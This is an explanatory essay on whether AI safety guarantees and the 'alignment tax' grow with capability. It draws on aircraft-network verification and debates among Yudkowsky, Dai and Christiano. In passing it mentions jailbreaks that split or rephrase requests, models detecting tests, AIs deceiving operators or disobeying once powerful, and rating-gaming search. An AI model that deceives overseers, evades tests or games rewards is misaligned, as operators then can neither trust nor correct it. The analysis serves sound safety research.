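# Do Safe AI Methods Scale Worse Than Unsafe Ones?

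## Safe methods, unsafe methods and what a guarantee is

A *safety guarantee* is a justified bound on how often, or under what conditions, a system violates a stated requirement. A *safe method* is a way of building or running AI that comes with a guarantee of some stated strength. An *unsafe method* is one that developers choose for capability alone. It comes with no guarantee, though the systems it produces may never hurt anyone. Many writers on AI risk hold that safe methods are at a disadvantage to unsafe ones and that the disadvantage grows as systems become more capable. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which guarantee they mean and how they measure the disadvantage.

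Engineers have tackled collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft in both ways. The ACAS Xu system takes in the distance, angle, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and once a second issues one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Its designers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the proposed replacement, a set of 45 neural networks that approximate the table in about 3 megabytes. Researchers tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters and estimated the chance of a near mid-air collision at about one in ten thousand.

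Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched for any starting position that would lead to a collision. They worked backwards from every possible collision to the states that could have led to it, and usually found an example within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. These failures occur under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, instant response and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Random simulation is a poor way to find them, and for aircraft that were also closing vertically, it produced roughly one collision in 21 million runs.

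They then added a step that rounds the aircraft's position, heading and speed to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite list of possible inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one and check the result. Checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes on one server, proved that aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second never collide under the rounded system. The original networks still allow a collision at 964 feet per second.

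The networks have the same weights in both versions, so a trained network can have a guarantee, at least in a small setting. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already verified two simplified systems of this type. Bak and Tran's technique works on a network of any size, provided there are few possible inputs. A language model has too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 prompts of just ten fragments.

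### How training works, and why it leaves no guarantee

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. A program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, works out for every weight which direction would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little that way. This is gradient descent, and one step of it is

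w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the average error on the examples, ∇L for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for a small step size. Developers of general-purpose models repeat the step over an immense body of text and images, then continue with further training that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the patterns a model uses come out of this optimisation; nobody writes them by hand.

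L is an average, so it can be low even if the output is disastrous for some input that was rare in the examples or missing from them. In the aircraft case, the networks learned to match a table, and a network can match it closely on nearly every input and still allow a collision. A guarantee must cover all inputs, or a known share of them, and the training procedure doesn't provide either kind.

An engineer can read the code of conventional software and reason about it. Engineers cannot easily do this with a model's weights, and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the image processing she uses to recognise her mother. For tasks like recognising a face, there is often no written description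 of correct behaviour to check a network against.

Developers do have testing, including red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find its failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release in 2022, but users got round its precautions within a day. Such attacks have since become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works. The same report finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes it harder to infer from a test how a model will behave in real use.

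### Grades of guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues break a guarantee into three parts. A *specification* states precisely what the system must or must not do. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *verifier* shows how far the system meets the specification, given the world model. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative assurance, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests and automated red-teaming fall in between. They regard only levels 8 and above as giving strong guarantees. A coarser ordering has four grades.

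The strongest guarantee is a proof. In the aircraft example, the specification is that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. The world model is a set of equations of motion in which the intruder flies straight, and the verifier is the exhaustive backward search.

A statistical bound allows some failures but limits their rate. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a million clean trials rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above three in a million. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses more elaborate methods to seek a probabilistic guarantee for networks modelled on the vertical version of the aircraft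 system. Engineers can also combine bounds. If two redundant detectors each fail at most once in a thousand times, and independently, both fail together at most once in a million. But two detectors that learned from the same data may well fail on the same inputs, in which case they could fail together more often than that.

The next level down is an argument from several kinds of evidence, which safety engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The evidence can include test results, monitoring and limits on what the system can access. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power (The Indian Express,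 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

The weakest grade is a track record. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still cover that distance without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. A worse problem is that other drivers may get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, so the record would no longer reflect current conditions. A proper statistical bound needs a sample chosen to represent the conditions of use, and a track record includes only the conditions that happened to occur.

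This ranking assumes that each guarantee's premises hold. A proof that relies on an inaccurate world model can be weaker evidence of safety than ten years of use without an incident.

### What a proof leaves out

For example, suppose someone proves, from a chip's circuit diagram and the theory of transistors, that a program cannot change memory cell 2. In an attack known as rowhammer, the program changes cells 1 and 3, on either side, so rapidly that the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2, even though the program never writes to it. The proof contains no mistake, but its world model left out this disturbance.

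Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field. They expect that building vastly superhuman AI at the present level of understanding would kill everybody, yet they do not demand provably safe AI. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, explains why. They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that such a standard would probably not be worth meeting even if anyone could. They accept justified risks, but object that disaster is the default outcome rather than a small residual chance. Showing that perfect proof is unattainable therefore does not contradict their position.

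Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model may be wrong, and suggest including that uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps meets its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in ten thousand, that bound is about 90 per cent over a thousand steps and 37 per cent over ten thousand. They add that every plan for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but the value of ε will usually come from testing and experience, so the highest grade of guarantee depends partly on the lower ones.

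Specifications also have gaps. The aircraft case uses a distance of 500 feet, which can be defined exactly. A proof that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm, but whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person who takes it. A developer could use a simpler specification, such as a list of forbidden topics, but the proof would then show only that the chatbot avoids those topics.

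### Four costs

Somebody has to find a safe method, build a system with it, certify the system and run it. Each step takes resources, and the amounts scale differently.

Finding a method takes research that only has to be done once, while building costs recur with each new system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from OpenAI's early ChatGPT period, counts the search for a solution that works at any scale as part of this one-time research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) reported that stricter security for OpenAI's training environments had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays.

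*Certification cost* is what it takes to show that a finished system meets its specification. For the rounded aircraft system, it was 32 minutes of computing plus the researchers' labour. For a frontier developer, it can be calendar time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and that these requirements slow its releases. Running costs come with every use. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its models' activity adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored activity uses.

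A saving on one bill can turn up as a charge on another. Swapping the aircraft table for networks cut storage by a factor of several hundred, and *Reluplex* (2017), an early work on verifying neural networks, remarked that the swap "presents new certification challenges". Rounding the inputs goes the other way, since it usually gives up a little performance and makes checking far easier. Research also lowers later bills. Bak and Tran compare their method with an earlier one that needed 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler system at fixed speeds. Theirs verified larger networks at the same speeds in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or some two processor-hours. (The earlier method could also allow for sensor error and pilot delay, so the comparison flatters theirs somewhat.)

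*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats lost performance as a running cost rather than a fifth kind of cost. If the safer model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, it needs twice the computing, an extra cost of 100 per cent. Delay is harder to convert into a running cost. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates date from performance and cost because a safe system might be as good and as cheap as the unsafe one and still arrive too late.

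### Level, growth and discovery

The claim that safety does not scale can mean at least three things. The *level claim* is that a safe method costs more than an unsafe one at the same capability. The *growth claim* is that the *safety tax*, also called the alignment tax, rises as capability rises. This tax is the extra cost of the safe method as a share of the unsafe method's cost at equal capability. The *discovery claim* is that safe methods take longer to find.

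Evidence for the level claim is fairly easy to get, and people often present it as evidence for the growth claim. Suppose an unsafe system costs $100 million and an equally capable safe one costs $120 million, a safety tax of 20 per cent. The unsafe version of the next, more capable generation costs $1 billion.

| How the extra cost behaves | Extra cost now | Extra cost next generation | Safety tax next generation |
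|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | $20 million | $20 million | 2% |
| Grows in proportion to the unsafe cost | $20 million | $200 million | 20% |
| Grows with the square of the unsafe cost | $20 million | $2 billion | 200% |

Today's measurement is consistent with every row, but the growth claim is true only in the last. In the middle row, the dollar gap grows tenfold while the tax stays constant.

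InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that the company trained on human feedback to follow instructions, seems to fit the top row. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives a "pretty rough" guess that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 cost to develop, and says that most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. If those figures are right, the level claim holds and the growth claim fails. But training on human feedback puts no bound on failures, so the figures give the cost of better behaviour without a guarantee. The essay also predicts that the technique will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and InstructGPT's cost is little guide to the cost of a replacement.

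OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring is also a single data point. The company has since come close to claiming that the burden of monitoring grows with capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in November 2026 the company proposed that the first industry-wide capability threshold should depend on monitoring, because model behaviour gets harder to track as systems become more capable. Testing whether monitoring also takes more resources would require comparing the resources needed for equally good monitoring at two or more levels of capability.

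The discovery claim can hold or fail independently of the other two. Researchers had trained networks for the aircraft task by 2016. In 2017, *Reluplex* could check properties of a single decision, such as whether the right advisory scores highest in a given region of inputs. As far as Bak and Tran know, the first proof that covered the aircraft's motion and let all the operating conditions vary came in 2022, and it held only for a narrow band of speeds. So it took six years to find a method that adds only a rounding step when the system runs. Conversely, checking every possible input one at a time is an obvious idea, but it is hopeless for a language model.

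## The argument that safe methods scale worse

A developer with a thousand times more computing power can train a far more capable model, but can hardly check any more of its possible inputs, since each extra word fragment multiplies the number of possible prompts by about 100,000. Much of the case for the growth claim generalises from contrasts like this. Different writers have supplied its parts, which fit together roughly as follows:

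1. Developers can buy capability with computing power and search, without understanding the systems they get.
2. A guarantee requires understanding or checking, and developers cannot buy these as readily with computing power.
3. Safe methods are a subset of all methods, so the best safe method cannot beat the best method overall.
4. As computing gets cheaper, therefore, safe methods fall further behind.

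The word "further" depends on the contrast between capability and guarantees. The only premise that holds by logic alone is the point about subsets, and it supports a much weaker claim than the conclusion.

### Capability without understanding

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Chess researchers spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program that searched huge numbers of possible moves beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Search and programs that learned by playing against themselves had similar success in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.

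He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as though they will always have the same amount of computing, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But vastly more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back, partly because it complicates a method and makes extra computing harder to use.

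If safety restrictions have the same effect, the growth claim follows. Suppose a safe project and an unsafe one start with equal budgets and performance, but the safe one gains only as much from a tenfold budget increase as the unsafe one gains from an eightfold increase. Each time the unsafe project's budget grows tenfold, the safe project needs about 12.8 times its previous budget to keep up. After three such increases, it needs about 2.1 times as much as the unsafe project, and the gap keeps widening.

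According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of chapter 14 of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), having more hardware at a given point means that people need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to use brute force, which probably makes the result more dangerous. Hardware and software can substitute for each other, so a developer with enough hardware can use worse algorithms. This suggests another way the safety tax could rise. When hardware is scarce, every developer has to work out something about how intelligence works, and a safety-minded developer can reuse that understanding for safety. When hardware is plentiful, other developers can skip this work, but the safety-minded developer still has to do it.

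Sutton was writing about performance, however, and was criticising researchers who build in their own ideas of how to solve a problem. The 500-foot requirement in the aircraft example contains no theory of how to fly, and Bak and Tran checked it on networks without changing their weights. So his lesson counts against safe methods that dictate how a system works inside, and much less against methods that check or limit what it does. His examples also come from tasks that are easy to score. A game has a winner, and a researcher can compare a program's transcript with what the speaker said. Search and learning are good at finding whatever a program can score, so they could find safe behaviour too if someone knew how to score it.

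### What a guarantee takes

Sometimes a developer lacks information that more computing cannot supply. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave the example of a model that learns to predict one quantity from another. If the inputs it receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data, statisticians can give good guarantees about its errors. If the new inputs are recognisably different, two models can make the same predictions on all the training data but very different ones on the new inputs, and no amount of computing on the old data will show which model to trust. The developer needs data from the new conditions or some understanding of what the model is doing.

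In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give a reason to think that guaranteeing safety gets harder at an increasing rate as AI systems become more powerful. They focus on failures that directly kill at least 10,000 people. They suppose that the harm a system can do rises with its power, perhaps without limit. Safety measures therefore have to come ever closer to perfection, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. They call the difficulty of approaching perfection the *perfection barrier* and compare it to darts. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target. Hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again.

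To illustrate how this would affect the safety tax with invented numbers, suppose each generation of AI costs ten times as much to build as the last and can do ten times as much damage. To keep the expected damage constant, each generation must fail a tenth as often as the last. If each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the cost of safety by 20, a tax of 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent in the next generation and 80 per cent in the one after. If the multiplier is 10, the tax stays at 20 per cent, and if it is smaller, the tax falls.

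The dartboard analogy doesn't show whether the multiplier is above ten. A player whose darts scatter evenly over the target needs ten times as many throws to hit the bullseye once as to hit the target once, and a player with any aim needs fewer. But safety is more like having to hit the bullseye every time, which means keeping every dart within an area about a third as wide as the target. How much more practice that takes depends on the player.

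In engineering, the multiplier depends on the method. A developer who runs ten times as many trials without a failure gets a bound on the failure rate that is ten times lower, so the multiplier for this kind of evidence is 10. Adding an independent detector that catches nine failures in ten also cuts the failure rate tenfold. If each detector costs the same, the cost of safety rises by a fixed amount while the cost of the system rises tenfold, so the tax falls. But this requires the detectors to fail independently, which gets harder to believe with each one added.

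Cappelen and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that such layers can keep adding up. Safety measures depend on programmers, regulators and devices such as power switches, and there is probably a limit to how reliable these can be, whatever the budget. They also consider the hope that AI systems will do the safety work themselves, so that developers could get guarantees by using more computing power after all. They reply that the same abilities can cause harm, and that even if the two stay evenly matched on average, the capacity for harm will sometimes be ahead. This assumes that a short lead is enough for a disaster, and they don't measure how often one would occur.

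They use these points in a stranger argument, that safety measures may do harm by postponing the first disaster until AI is more powerful. They compare this to giving chalk to a climber who is bound to fall, so that she falls from higher up. That conclusion could hold even if safety measures took no extra resources and didn't reduce performance, so it is not evidence about the safety tax.

### What the subset argument proves

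Let K(c) be the cost of the cheapest method that reaches capability c, and let Kₛ(c) be the cost of the cheapest safe method that does. Every safe method is also a method, so Kₛ(c) cannot be lower than K(c), and the safety tax satisfies

T(c) = Kₛ(c)/K(c) − 1 ≥ 0

This shows that the best safe method needs at least as many resources as the best method overall. The tax could still be zero at every level of capability, or it could stay constant, rise or fall as capability increases.

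Certification makes the result slightly stronger. Suppose the cheapest safe method includes a certification step that costs V(c), and the system would work just as well without it. A rival can copy everything else and skip that step, so K(c) is at most Kₛ(c) − V(c), and the tax is at least V(c)/K(c). The level claim is therefore true whenever certification costs something and adds nothing to performance. Proving the growth claim this way would require showing that V(c) rises faster than K(c), which is an empirical question.

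Some people hold a stronger version, that for almost any goal and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. Even if this is right, the difference could be a tenth of a per cent. It is more promising to add a threshold of capability, below which perhaps almost every system is harmless and above which a growing share are dangerous. Insisting on safety would then sacrifice little or no performance until systems passed the threshold. The loss would then grow, at least for a while, but this conclusion follows from the assumption about where the dangerous systems are.

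### Complexity

A safe system could be as capable as any other but harder to build. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued this in an early 2017 exchange with MIRI researchers and Paul Christiano of OpenAI. Dai thought that efficient aligned AIs, meaning ones that pursue what people value, almost certainly exist among all possible designs. But he expected them to take much more time and other resources to build because they are more complex, and complexity adds to the work of designing, coding, maintaining and securing a system.

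Dai compared an aligned system with a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of a powerful AI with a trivial goal. The aligned system has at its core a human controller or a complex process for working out what people value. Dai asked readers to consider what it would take to secure that core. He added that the system's engineers also have to produce ever better versions without losing its alignment to values that are complex and partly unknown. Christiano replied that he accepted alignment would take extra work, and hoped only that this work would grow more slowly than the work on the system itself.

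Most of Dai's argument supports the level claim. Human values do not become more complicated when a model gets bigger, so the effort of conveying them could shrink as a share of the total. A paperclip maximiser is also an odd comparison, because a company that ignores safety altogether still needs a product that does what its customers want, which brings in much of the same complexity.

Dai came closer to the growth claim later in the exchange, suggesting that aligned AIs might have to wait while slow humans decided how they could safely improve themselves or merge with other systems, while unaligned AIs would go ahead. People will not think much faster in future. An hour's wait for approval adds little to a month of work, but it accounts for nearly all the time spent on a task that takes a minute.

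### Yudkowsky's claim about time

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the technical explanation website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) estimates how much alignment delays the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can handle intellectual work in general. He compares two projects with the same ideas about capability and similar computing resources. One takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent, and it produces an aligned advanced AI. In the ordinary case, he claims, the careful project takes at least 50 per cent more serial time (time that a project cannot save by doing more things at once) or two years more, whichever is less.

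So if the careless project takes t years, the careful one takes at least

t + min(0.5t, 2)

Two years become at least three, four become at least six, and ten become at least twelve. Beyond four years, the minimum delay stays at two years, so it shrinks as a share of the original time, to 20 per cent in the ten-year case. He meant this as a minimum and may well have expected longer delays, but the claim does not imply that the delay grows with capability.

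It is a level claim that is partly about discovery, since Yudkowsky expects that one of the important safety ideas may require solving a deep problem in AI. It also differs from a safety tax in two ways. First, the comparison may not be at equal capability, because the careless project ends up with an unlimited superintelligence and the careful one only with an "advanced AI". Second, a 25 per cent chance of success is far below a guarantee.

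His evidence is mostly a set of comparisons with other kinds of engineering. He gives no sources for the figures in them.

| Comparison | What Yudkowsky takes from it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets | Most of the cost of a rocket goes on stopping it from exploding | Level |
| The simplest rocket and the simplest airplane | The rocket is harder to build because it undergoes much greater forces | Growth, if more capable AI puts its safeguards under more strain |
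| Space probes | Nobody can correct a probe after launch, so it needs much more checking beforehand | Level |
| NASA software | Some projects produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line | Level |
| OpenBSD, an operating system that its developers designed for security | The code is more minimal than in larger Linux projects, and approving each element probably added far more than 50 per cent to the time | Level |
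| Encryption | An amateur puts in far less effort than the cryptographers who try to make a channel secure | Level and discovery |

The NASA figure would be a safety tax of 9,900 per cent. But it is a single ratio, and supporting the growth claim would require ratios for both small and large programs. There is some reason to expect the ratio to rise with program size. A program with 100 components has 4,950 pairs of components that might interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 components has 499,500. If reviewers had to consider every pair, ten times the code would mean about a hundred times the checking. Programmers avoid most of this checking by dividing software into modules that interact only in a few specified ways, but the weights of a neural network do not come divided into such modules.

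The rocket comparison has a different weakness. A rocket that explodes is useless to its owner, so every rocket builder pays to prevent explosions, and none is undercut by a competitor who doesn't. AI is similar only to the extent that the failures safe methods prevent would also make the product hard to sell. A chatbot that insults its users would lose customers, but a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop obeying might sell well until then.

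Yudkowsky also argues that engineers who don't know which part of a system will fail have to strengthen all of it. The Space Shuttle's weak part turned out to be the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but nobody could have protected only those without knowing in advance. This is a good argument for the level claim, and it shows how understanding a system saves money. It could also support the growth claim if systems gain parts faster than engineers learn which ones matter.

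The burdens he expects include a separate AI to inspect the first one, human approval of major events, and a ban on large neural networks wherever engineers need to see what is going on. OpenAI already monitors its models in a similar but more modest way to the inspecting AI. He also expects a careful project to let the AI optimise only small pieces of itself, so people would have to build by hand what a careless project would get from self-improvement. This burden is the most likely to grow, because the better a system is at improving itself, the more a project loses by restricting it.

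Yudkowsky adds that people habitually underestimate AI problems, and mentions that researchers once assigned computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. But vision was a capability problem, and if people underestimate everything, the careless project will run late too. The safe project need not then take any longer relative to the careless one. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently general AI might solve problems like vision as a by-product, whereas intelligence does not produce alignment by itself. That is plausible, but the rest of his argument then depends on it.

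### Principled and messy AI

Safety researchers already disagreed about whether safe AI has to give up the advantages of brute computing. MIRI (2017) noted in its February newsletter that its researchers and Christiano were following different research directions, and Taylor described the intuitions behind each. Both sides accepted that a highly capable AI could have almost any goal and would by default seek resources and deceive its operators. They disagreed about whether to develop "principled" AI, based on theories like Bayesian probability, or to find ways to align the "messy" AI produced by gradient descent or brute-force search.

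MIRI's researchers hoped to understand intelligence in general as clearly as people understand an algorithm like minimax, which plays chess by assuming the opponent will always make the best reply and choosing the move with the least bad outcome. A person can follow the algorithm's steps and explain why it made a given move. The researchers thought it would be strange to feel confident that a system was aligned without a similar understanding of intelligence, and that mainstream research mostly hid the confusing parts inside a black box.

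Christiano thought that safety researchers, a small minority in AI, were unlikely to invent more capable methods than everyone else. He also thought that good reasoning may be as messy as biology, with no simple theory behind it. He therefore wanted to take whatever technique worked and adapt it to produce aligned systems. If an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent optimised some proxy for competence, he thought researchers should look for a system optimised the same way for both competence and alignment.

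The scaling argument affects the two routes differently. Sutton's history is evidence against the principled route, because systems that embody their designers' theory of intelligence have tended to lose to search and learning. Developers on the messy route still benefit from extra computing, but they have to find another way to get the guarantee. Taylor saw a further difficulty with the messy route, which is that Christiano needed a recipe for each kind of AI that anyone might build, while the principled route needs only one good system. If even one kind could not be aligned, Christiano's approach would fail.

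One participant in the exchange thought the choice between principled and messy methods was a false one, because what matters is what people can prove about an algorithm, not how tidy it looks. Others doubted that anyone would need a formal proof. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI as messy and not yet made precise. Large-scale training has since produced every leading general-purpose model, while the principled approach has produced no competitive system. This does not show that anyone has found a guarantee for the messy approach.

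### What the growth claim would need

A participant in the same exchange described what evidence of a lasting disadvantage might look like. Researchers would make aligned versions of one algorithm after another, and each would be weaker than the original because it lacked some source of the original's power. They would study what was missing and build an aligned version of that too, but the result would still be weaker, and there would be good reason to think this would continue indefinitely.

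A quantitative test compares the extra cost of safety, E, with the cost of the unsafe system, K. If E grows in proportion to K^α, the safety tax rises when α is greater than 1, stays level when α equals 1 and falls when α is smaller. Suppose K goes from $100 million to $1 billion while E goes from $20 million to $350 million. Then α is log(17.5)/log(10), or about 1.24, and the tax rises from 20 to 35 per cent. To estimate α for real systems, researchers would have to do the following:

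- Fix the specification and the strength of the guarantee, or state how much stronger the guarantee must become as the possible damage increases. A tax can rise simply because people ask for more.
- Build or find safe and unsafe systems of equal capability at three or more levels, far enough apart for a trend to show above the noise.
- Count the costs of building, certifying and running each system, and record any delay. The one-time cost of inventing the method belongs to the discovery claim and needs a separate account.
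- Use the best safe method and the best unsafe method available at each level. A safe method that someone designed for small models will look bad on large ones even if a better one exists.
- Make all the comparisons at about the same date. Better methods cut the computing needed to verify aircraft networks at fixed speeds roughly a hundredfold, and a comparison across those years would have mixed that saving with any effect of scale.

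## How the extra cost of safety can grow with capability

Suppose safety adds 10 per cent to the cost of an AI system today, and a later unsafe system costs a thousand times as much as today's. The safety tax on the later system could be a third of 1 per cent or more than 300 per cent, depending on a single exponent. Let C be the cost of the unsafe system and S the extra cost of a safe one. A simple rule for how they grow together is

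S = kC^a

which makes the safety tax

S/C = kC^(a − 1)

If C is measured as a multiple of the cost of today's system, k is today's tax. The exponent a is the same quantity as α, which a test of the growth claim would have to estimate.

| Exponent a | Tax today | After C grows 10 times | After 100 times | After 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
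| 1.1 | 10% | 12.6% | 15.8% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 32% | 100% | 316% |

The disagreement about whether safety scales is about the exponent a, while most measurements of the safety tax are closer to measurements of the coefficient k. Lowering k helps at every scale, but the benefit may not last. If a is 1.5, a tenfold reduction in k is offset once C has grown a hundredfold, but if a is 1.1, that takes ten-billionfold growth. So the growth claim could be true and still hardly matter if a is only slightly above 1.

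Real safety costs have several parts, and the part with the largest exponent eventually dominates. Suppose nine-tenths of today's 10 per cent tax goes to one-time research and the other tenth goes to checking, whose cost grows with an exponent of 1.5. The tax falls to about 4 per cent when C has grown tenfold, but it is back at 10 per cent after a hundredfold increase and reaches 32 per cent after a thousandfold one. Someone who compared only the first two systems would conclude that the growth claim was false.

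The earliest use of the term in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is from a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, describes two extremes. In the best case, an aligned system performs as well as any other, so there is no reason to build an unaligned one. In the worst case, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Between these extremes, people can agree to accept the tax or try to reduce it, either by advancing the algorithms that are easiest to align or by making existing ones easier to align.

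*The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that alignment could make a system better on balance, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that alignment training has sometimes raised scores on standard tests. Both points are consistent with the argument that the best safe method can't beat the best method overall. A developer who cares only about capability can adopt any safety technique that improves performance, so a negative tax shows that the unsafe system in the comparison was not the best one available.

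### Christiano's standard

Some researchers have tried to specify in advance how slowly the extra cost must grow. In the slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) takes as a benchmark any AI system that somebody knows how to build. The goal is to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient, using a method that keeps working as the benchmark's ingredients, such as its learning algorithm, improve. A method that relies on people checking every answer would stop working once the answers became too difficult to check.

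Christiano's own candidate would let developers replace its learning algorithm whenever someone invents a better one. An expert trains a weak agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to make decisions that earn a reward. The expert and the agent then work together, thinking for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats with stronger agents. This would meet the standard if the expert and agent together always outperformed the agent alone and stayed aligned, which Christiano listed among the problems still to solve.

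Christiano thought that if researchers met the standard, nobody would have a reason to prefer an unaligned system. If they fell short, developers would be tempted to skimp on alignment, and the problem would become partly legal and political. Its difficulty would then depend on how close researchers had come to the standard.

In his 2017 exchange with Dai, Christiano at first asked for even more. He wanted a way to turn an arbitrary AI into an aligned one with a constant amount of work, which corresponds to an exponent of zero. Dai asked what the work should be constant relative to, and said that if Christiano meant one procedure for every possible AI, it obviously didn't exist. Christiano conceded that constant effort was too strong a demand and restated the goal in terms of research programmes, such as the search for better model designs and training algorithms to run on ever larger hardware.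 For each programme, he wanted a recipe for turning its intermediate products into a benign AI that can compete with the programme's own output. Ideally, the added effort would be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the effort spent on the programme itself.

The concession is reasonable, because constant effort would mean that the amount of work needed to align a small project's product also had to be enough for a huge project's, however many new kinds of model the huge project had invented. Sublinear effort allows extra work for each invention, and the tax still approaches zero as projects grow. If a is 0.5 and a programme grows from 100 researcher-years to 10,000, alignment work that started at 20 researcher-years grows to 200, and the tax falls from 20 to 2 per cent.

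Christiano considered it an open question whether sublinear effort is achievable. He didn't see why the overhead should obviously be around 100 per cent rather than 1 per cent. He guessed that it is sublinear, though he also found linear overhead quite plausible. He worried most about an algorithm that learns to predict how people would rate a translation and then searches for the translation with the highest predicted rating. The difficulty is presumably that a powerful search can find text that gets a high rating for some reason other than being a good translation. Christiano thought this problem might have no solution, which would make his most ambitious goal impossible.

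But with linear overhead, a is 1, so the tax stays constant. Even the outcome Christiano feared would support only the level claim. The growth claim requires evidence that the overhead is worse than linear, which he doesn't try to provide with his examples.

Christiano expected that some research programmes would fail the test, and that some of these could be shown to fail it. He thought he could persuade people to treat those with care. Dai doubted this, expecting developers to assume there was some other way to build a competitive aligned AI. Christiano answered that developers only needed to agree that one programme was dangerous. They could then switch to another, or continue and accept that they needed other precautions.

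Dai also objected that recipes for aligning the products of two research programmes might not work for a combination of the two. A developer might combine ideas from both into a more efficient system that nobody can align at a sublinear cost. There could also be a recipe for the combination but none for either programme alone. Dai concluded that the standard makes sense only when applied to all the world's AI research as a single programme.

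Christiano replied that he hoped to get A working, then B, then the two together, and so on, prioritizing the combinations developers seemed likely to use. He expected that anyone who could handle A and B separately could often handle them together, although some interactions would cause new problems. How fast the safety work grows depends largely on how often that happens. Ten techniques can be combined in 1,013 ways, and each extra technique roughly doubles the number. If most combinations needed their own recipe, the work would grow far faster than the number of techniques, but it might not if developers used only a few combinations. Christiano added that his plan had little chance without new abstractions, meaning general ideas that each cover many cases.

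*What is it to solve the alignment problem* uses a less demanding standard, under which we can solve the problem without being confident that the solution will keep working for systems as intelligent as physics allows.

### Taxes that rise and then fall

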